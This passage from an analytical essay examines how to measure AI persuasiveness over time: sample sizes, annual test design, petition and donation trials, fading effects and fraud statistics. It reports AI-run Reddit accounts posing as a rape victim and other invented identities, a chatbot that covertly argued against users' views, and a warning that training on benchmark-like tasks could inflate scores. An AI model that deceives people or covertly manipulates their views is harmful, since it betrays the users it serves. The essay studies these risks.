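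For attitudes, the formula is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d², where d is the difference to detect and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary between people. The SD can be estimated from the published results of the Levers experiments, where the gain from the information prompt had a margin of error of about 0.45 pp, or a standard error of 0.23 pp. If the eight persuasion strategies shared the 91,000 conversations equally, each had about 11,400, and the SD was about 0.23 / √(2 / 11,400), or 17.5 points.

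With that SD, detecting a 1 pp difference between two models takes about 4,800 people per group. If the SD were 25 points, as it might be if the analysis left out people's opinions before the conversation, it would take about 9,800 per group. Detecting a 2 pp difference with the original SD takes about 1,200 per group, because doubling the difference cuts the required sample to a quarter.

These figures assume that both models argue in the same round. If researchers test them in different years and use an anchor model to correct for changes in participants, the estimate again combines four results. Detecting a 1 pp difference would then take about 9,600 people in each of four groups, or more than 38,000 in all. Retesting last year's model beside the new one therefore requires only about a quarter as many participants.

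### Charting traps

Many charts of AI progress plot only the best result so far, as AISI's December 2025 report does. This is reasonable for showing what the strongest available system can do, but the line can never fall, and measurement error alone will push it up. If eight models all have a true persuasive effect of 10 pp and each measurement has a standard error of 1 pp, the line will reach about 11.4 pp on average by the eighth model. Plotting every model's result with its interval avoids this problem.

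Scales with a floor or ceiling can make steady progress look like a slowdown or a sudden jump. Raising a click rate from 44 to 54 percent multiplies the odds of a click by about 1.5. The same increase in odds starting from 90 percent would raise the rate by only about 3 percentage points.

A single pass-or-fail test can't give a yearly rate, because a model can go from failing to passing through a small improvement or an enormous one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. This is an important result about what the newer models can do, but it doesn't show how much they improved.

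The choice of dates can change a yearly rate as much as the scores can. Suppose a team tests one model in January and a newer one in July, and finds a gain of 3 percentage points. That is 6 points a year by test date, but only 2 points a year by release date if the models came out 18 months apart. Release dates are the right ones for measuring how fast models improve, but test dates still belong in the record because participants change too. The exact model version also belongs there, since AISI got better hacking results from a later version of Claude Mythos Preview released under the same name.

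Missing results can also create an apparent trend. A small trial that finds a large gain is more likely to attract attention than one that finds nothing, and small trials exaggerate the gains they find. Companies can stop publishing results. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, and Hoxhunt has claimed another AI win for 2026 without giving failure rates. METR warns that its own list of results is not a complete record of the most capable models.

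Persuasion results also arrive late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model on its software tasks, whereas an experiment with thousands of people can take months. Linch notes that before the expert contest appeared in June 2026, studies had covered only models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in that contest came out in early 2026, and by 1 December AISI had published hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A chart of persuasion results can appear to flatten at the right only because nobody has tested the latest models yet.

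### A design for yearly measurement

A good annual test would randomly assign people to the groups below during the same weeks. With 1,200 people in each group, or 8,400 in total, it could detect a difference of 2 percentage points between any two groups.

| Group | What it is for |
|---|---|
| New model, fixed prompt | Progress under unchanged conditions |
| Last year's model, fixed prompt | Direct comparison with the new model |
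| New model, best-effort prompt | What the new model can do with careful preparation |
| Last year's model, best-effort prompt | Whether preparation helps the older model as much |
| Long-term anchor, fixed prompt | Link to all earlier years |
| Human persuaders | AI's lead over people this year |
| Control | Size of each persuasive effect |

The yearly rate is the measured difference between the new model and last year's, divided by the number of years between their release dates. Both models should come from the same company and product line, because differences between companies could otherwise hide the change over time. An organisation with more money could add pairs of models from other companies, but each pair would need its own groups.

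The long-term anchor should be an open model, stored with the software and settings that run it. A second anchor from another company would be worth paying for, since Grok 4's odd results in the seven-model study show how much can depend on a single anchor.

The human group needs the same conditions every year and is also the most expensive. At a median of 14 minutes each, 1,200 conversations take 280 hours, which would cost about £39,000 at the rate paid to the canvassers in the expert contest. Spreading the conversations over many persuaders is better than relying on a few, because one unusually good or bad persuader can distort a small group's results.

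About half the topics should stay the same each year and half should be new. The repeated topics make the years comparable, and the new ones guard against models that have learned the test. For example, *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the tasks behind METR's plot take people between one and four hours, and that their subjects are public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. If a new model's lead over the old one is much larger on the repeated topics than on the new ones, familiarity may be part of the reason. With 1,200 people per group, though, the gap between the two leads would need to be about 3 percentage points to stand out from chance.

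The fixed prompt should stay the same word for word. For the best-effort prompt, the testers should give each model the same amount of preparation, such as two weeks of work and 200 pilot conversations. The two results measure different things, so averaging them would hide useful information. The gap between them can be large. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, one recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million.

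The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting any data. It should specify the main comparison, the outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the treatment of refusals. It should also commit them to publishing the results, whatever they are. Small technical choices can change the estimated trend. METR (2026) found that one setting in its curve fitting had tended to lower the 50 percent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster. METR corrected the mistake openly, but a researcher who chooses such settings after seeing the results could easily settle on the ones that give the more striking trend.

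### When an old model is withdrawn

Companies regularly retire old models, often before the next annual round of testing. If the company gives notice, the testers should run the old model one last time alongside the model that will replace it as the anchor. If the replacement is 2 percentage points more persuasive than the old model, and a new model beats the replacement by 3 points the next year, the new model is an estimated 5 points more persuasive than the retired one.

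Each link of this kind adds uncertainty. With 1,200 people per group, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for one link, 2.0 for two and 2.8 for four. The main reason to keep a stored open model in every round is to avoid this added uncertainty by connecting any two years directly.

If a model becomes unavailable before an overlapping test, the researchers should end its series and start a new one. Joining the two series would count the effects of any change in participants or topics as a change in AI. METR faced a similar problem when it introduced its new task set without retesting models from before 2023. It published a combined trend using the old scores for those models, but said growth rates over the whole period were not directly comparable.

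Researchers can save single written messages and show them to new participants years later, even if the model that wrote them no longer exists. They can't do the same with conversations, because the model's replies depend on what each person says.

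## Checking laboratory gains against behaviour outside the laboratory

Even a well-run annual test measures people who are paid to read and reply, and who usually only rate their views on a slider afterwards. Each year's models could shift those ratings further without having any more influence on what people do. Several recent experiments therefore asked participants for a signature or money, and a few were run outside surveys altogether.

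### Signing petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to talk 14,779 UK adults into signing real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of mother pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate web page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

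The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 pp in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 pp in the second, in March 2026. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could give the organisation part of a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4, and the AI increased the average gift by 8 pence. In the second, they decided where a 25 pence donation should go, and the AI increased the share who chose the organisation by 6.1 pp.

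The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 pp over six months may not all reflect progress in the models, because the second experiment also replaced two of the eight petitions and added seven persuasion strategies. With a strategy that both experiments used, presenting facts about the issue, the effect rose from about 12 to 16.2 pp. Newer models and the new petitions may each account for part of that four-point rise. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were tested in both experiments, so comparing their results across the two could help separate these causes.

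The experiments also tested whether the set-ups that changed opinions most got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so the experiments could have missed a fairly strong link.

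Other results make a weak link between changing opinions and getting signatures more believable. The factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, while a prompt that let the model choose from all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. The opinion change also came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from those who did.

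Most studies of persuasion measure only opinions, so a yearly series built from them may be a poor guide to how people act. A developer could train a model to supply more facts and raise its attitude score without making it any better at getting supporters to sign anything.

### Pennies from a bonus

The expert contest included a separate trial of charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

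The November 2026 version of the paper describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Earlier figures of 17.2 pence for AI and 6.4 pence for the canvassers gave the "nearly 3x" that Linch quotes. AI's lead of about 15 pence is a more useful figure than either multiple, because the canvassers' effect is small and uncertain, which makes the multiples not very stable. In the earlier analysis, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8 pence. If their true effect were 3 pence, AI's 21.3 pence would be seven times as much, and if it were 12 pence, less than twice as much.

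The 15 pence was also money that participants had just received from the researchers. AppcoUK's canvassers had earlier raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and those donors gave their own money. In the trial, a canvasser on £140 an hour cost about £23 per conversation and brought in less than 7 pence extra. No charity would raise money this way, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI would beat canvassers at their usual job.

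Linch says the paper substantially overstates its results. That is a fair criticism of the headline, but the experiment still shows that AI's advantage extends beyond answers on an opinion scale. The researchers themselves describe the donation as low-stakes.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the expert contest again. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points. About 15 percent of AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. The researchers detected no remaining effect on donations.

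The researchers did not preregister this follow-up (publish a plan for it in advance), so its exact figures deserve less confidence than the original ones. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who ignore it. The donation result is particularly hard to interpret because, if the effect on giving had faded as much as the effect on attitudes, about 3 pence would remain, which is less than the original trial's margin of error of about 6 pence.

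Studies with shorter follow-ups have found more lasting change. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* also cites evidence that attitude changes can last for weeks. These findings are compatible with the ten-month result, since an effect can last two months and be mostly gone after ten.

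Fading matters less to a campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election than to a government trying to change a country's attitudes, because the government needs the effect to last. Fading also makes progress harder to measure. If a new model shifts opinion by 2 pp more than last year's and 15 percent of that remains after ten months, the difference is then 0.3 pp. Detecting it would take about 53,000 people in each group, by the formula in the previous section.

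### The secret Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They had AI-run accounts argue with users of ChangeMyView, the forum on which OpenAI based one of its tests. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed people's minds. Some of the accounts falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

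The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and some were discussing painful subjects with someone whose experiences were invented. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will not ask for consent either. That is a good argument about the methods, but the setting is much less typical. People post on ChangeMyView to invite others to change their minds, and it is harder to persuade someone who has not asked for a political discussion.

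The percentile is also a poor measure of how persuasive the accounts were. If most users hardly ever change anyone's mind, an account that succeeds once in ten attempts could rank near the top. The accounts were compared with whoever happened to post, not with people randomly assigned to answer the same posts. The ranking doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the false identities, and a supposed victim's story of abuse may persuade people even if the reasoning is weak.

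GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, 20 points below the Zurich result, but the two tests used different measures. OpenAI asked paid graders to compare individual replies, while the Zurich figure ranks accounts by how often they changed a poster's mind. Linch suggests the gap shows that laboratory tests understate what models can do, but it reflects the change of measure as well as any real difference. No responsible research group could repeat the Zurich experiment with a newer model, so it will probably remain a single data point.

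### The dispute over real-world influence

Despite the expert contest, Linch places AI's broad persuasive ability between that of the median person and that of the median professional. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finding no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

Much of Tadepalli's case comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. If the adverts had won over many voters, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

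This evidence makes a huge effect unlikely, but a modest one could easily go undetected. An advert that AI helped to produce can't answer objections as a chatbot can, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots. Polls miss for many reasons, so nobody could detect a one-point effect of AI within a four-point error. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the ones it misses may be better run.

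The experimenters have much stronger evidence about what happens once a conversation starts, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' expert contest. Tadepalli also describes an experiment published in *Nature*, in which AI models talked to voters before elections in the US, Canada and Poland and had several times the effect of typical political adverts.

Some researchers think that even these results understate what an unrestrained user could achieve. Experimenters have to get consent, tell people afterwards if the AI misled them, and keep conversations short. Someone running a fraud or a propaganda campaign could have a model invent a life story and stay in touch with a target for months. Linch accepts that tests may not bring out everything the latest models can do.

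The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues lend this argument some support. Participants whom the AI talked into a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than did those it talked out of one, and they came away trusting AI more. People who have been misled may therefore be happy to continue the conversation. But people in the quiz study became harder to fool within ten questions, so a longer deception may not always work better.

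The two sides disagree less than it seems. Every participant in the experiments had a conversation because the researchers paid for it, whereas Tadepalli's examples also depend on first getting someone's attention.

### From one conversation to a population

A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches, how many of them are willing to talk, and how much each conversation changes their minds. Tadepalli reports how willing voters were to talk in one midterm campaign that used chatbots to send text messages. Only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more.

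The table shows these rates applied to a million voters, using 15 percent for the share who stay and assuming that a full conversation brings 10 more people in every hundred over to the campaign's side. The last row shows the result if the gains fade as attitudes did in the expert contest.

| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Stay for a long conversation | 15% | 2,550 |
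| Change sides | 10% | 255 |
| Still on that side ten months later | 15% | 38 |

An effect of 10 pp per conversation averages out to less than 0.03 pp across all the voters who received a text. This estimate is a little low, because a conversation can persuade someone in much less than an hour. But even if everyone who replied had a full conversation, the campaign would win over only 1,700 people. An advert that all million people saw would need an effect of 0.17 pp to match that.

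Doubling the model's persuasiveness, the reply rate or the size of the mailing list would double the result, but the mailing list is much easier to increase in practice. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A 20 percent rise in AI's effect per conversation over a year could therefore matter less than a change in who has access to a large audience.

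Willingness to talk also affects who gets persuaded. The 1.7 percent who reply to a political text may be mostly existing supporters, which would leave few minds to change, although the petition experiments suggest that supporters are the easiest to persuade to act. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that their 14-minute conversations would be difficult to reproduce without paying participants.

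A chatbot that people already use every day doesn't have this problem. Kalla (2026) tested this situation in a field experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

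Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be at most about 0.09 standard deviations, so the stealth effect may well have been zero.

Repeated exposure evidently had far less effect than one direct argument. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so it may have had few chances, or people may have paid little attention to political remarks while trying to do something else. A more persuasive model would help only with the second problem, so next year's model could raise the 21 pp effect considerably without changing the 1 pp effect.

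Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a campaign that has to find its own audience. But for a company that controls a popular chatbot, even a small effect could be important. If the 1 pp effect is real, a chatbot with 20 million users would change the answers of 200,000 people, far more than the text campaign in the table. Kalla's experiment covered only one policy, though, and users might notice if a chatbot did the same on many subjects.

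### Fraud losses and incident counts

Fraud statistics are a tempting measure of AI deception because governments publish them every year and they seem to avoid the problem of artificial settings, since the victims and losses are real. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints from victims in 2023, with $12.5 billion in reported losses, and about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with $16.6 billion in reported losses.

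Losses rose by a third while complaints fell by 2 percent, so the figures could be cited for or against the view that AI was making fraud more effective. Neither figure separates frauds that used AI from those that didn't, and the totals include crimes that involve little or no persuasion.

Reported fraud losses are the product of four quantities: the number of attempts, the share that succeed, the average amount lost, and the share of losses that victims report. Suppose that automation lets criminals send 50 percent more messages, the average loss rises by 10 percent, and victims become 10 percent more likely to report a loss. Reported losses then rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.8, even though each message is no more convincing than before.

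In this example, AI could still be responsible for most of the extra harm, because it made the messages cheaper to send. But the 80 percent increase does not measure improvement in the models' ability to deceive. Losses can rise in a year when no new model comes out if criminals switch from writing their own messages to using a two-year-old model. Losses may also fall while models get better at deceiving people, if banks start delaying suspicious payments.

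Counts of AI incidents also miss cases where nobody notices that AI was involved. The victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. The count will rise as investigators get better at recognising AI text, even if criminals use AI no more than before, and it may fall as models write more naturally. The University of Bath describes cases from AI developers' own reports, including a China-based operation that produced polarising posts for both sides of politics. Such reports are good evidence that people use AI to try to influence others, but the number of reports depends on how hard the developers look, and a published post may have persuaded nobody.

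The most informative official figure would be the success rate per attempt. An email provider knows roughly how many people received a particular scam message, and banks know how many customers reported paying. If they combined their records under the same definitions every year, they could show whether a typical message was fooling a larger share of its recipients. That rate would also depend on the public's caution and the criminals' skill, not just the quality of the models. But if it stayed flat for several years while newer models kept scoring higher in controlled tests, that would be a strong sign that the laboratory gains were not making real scams more successful.
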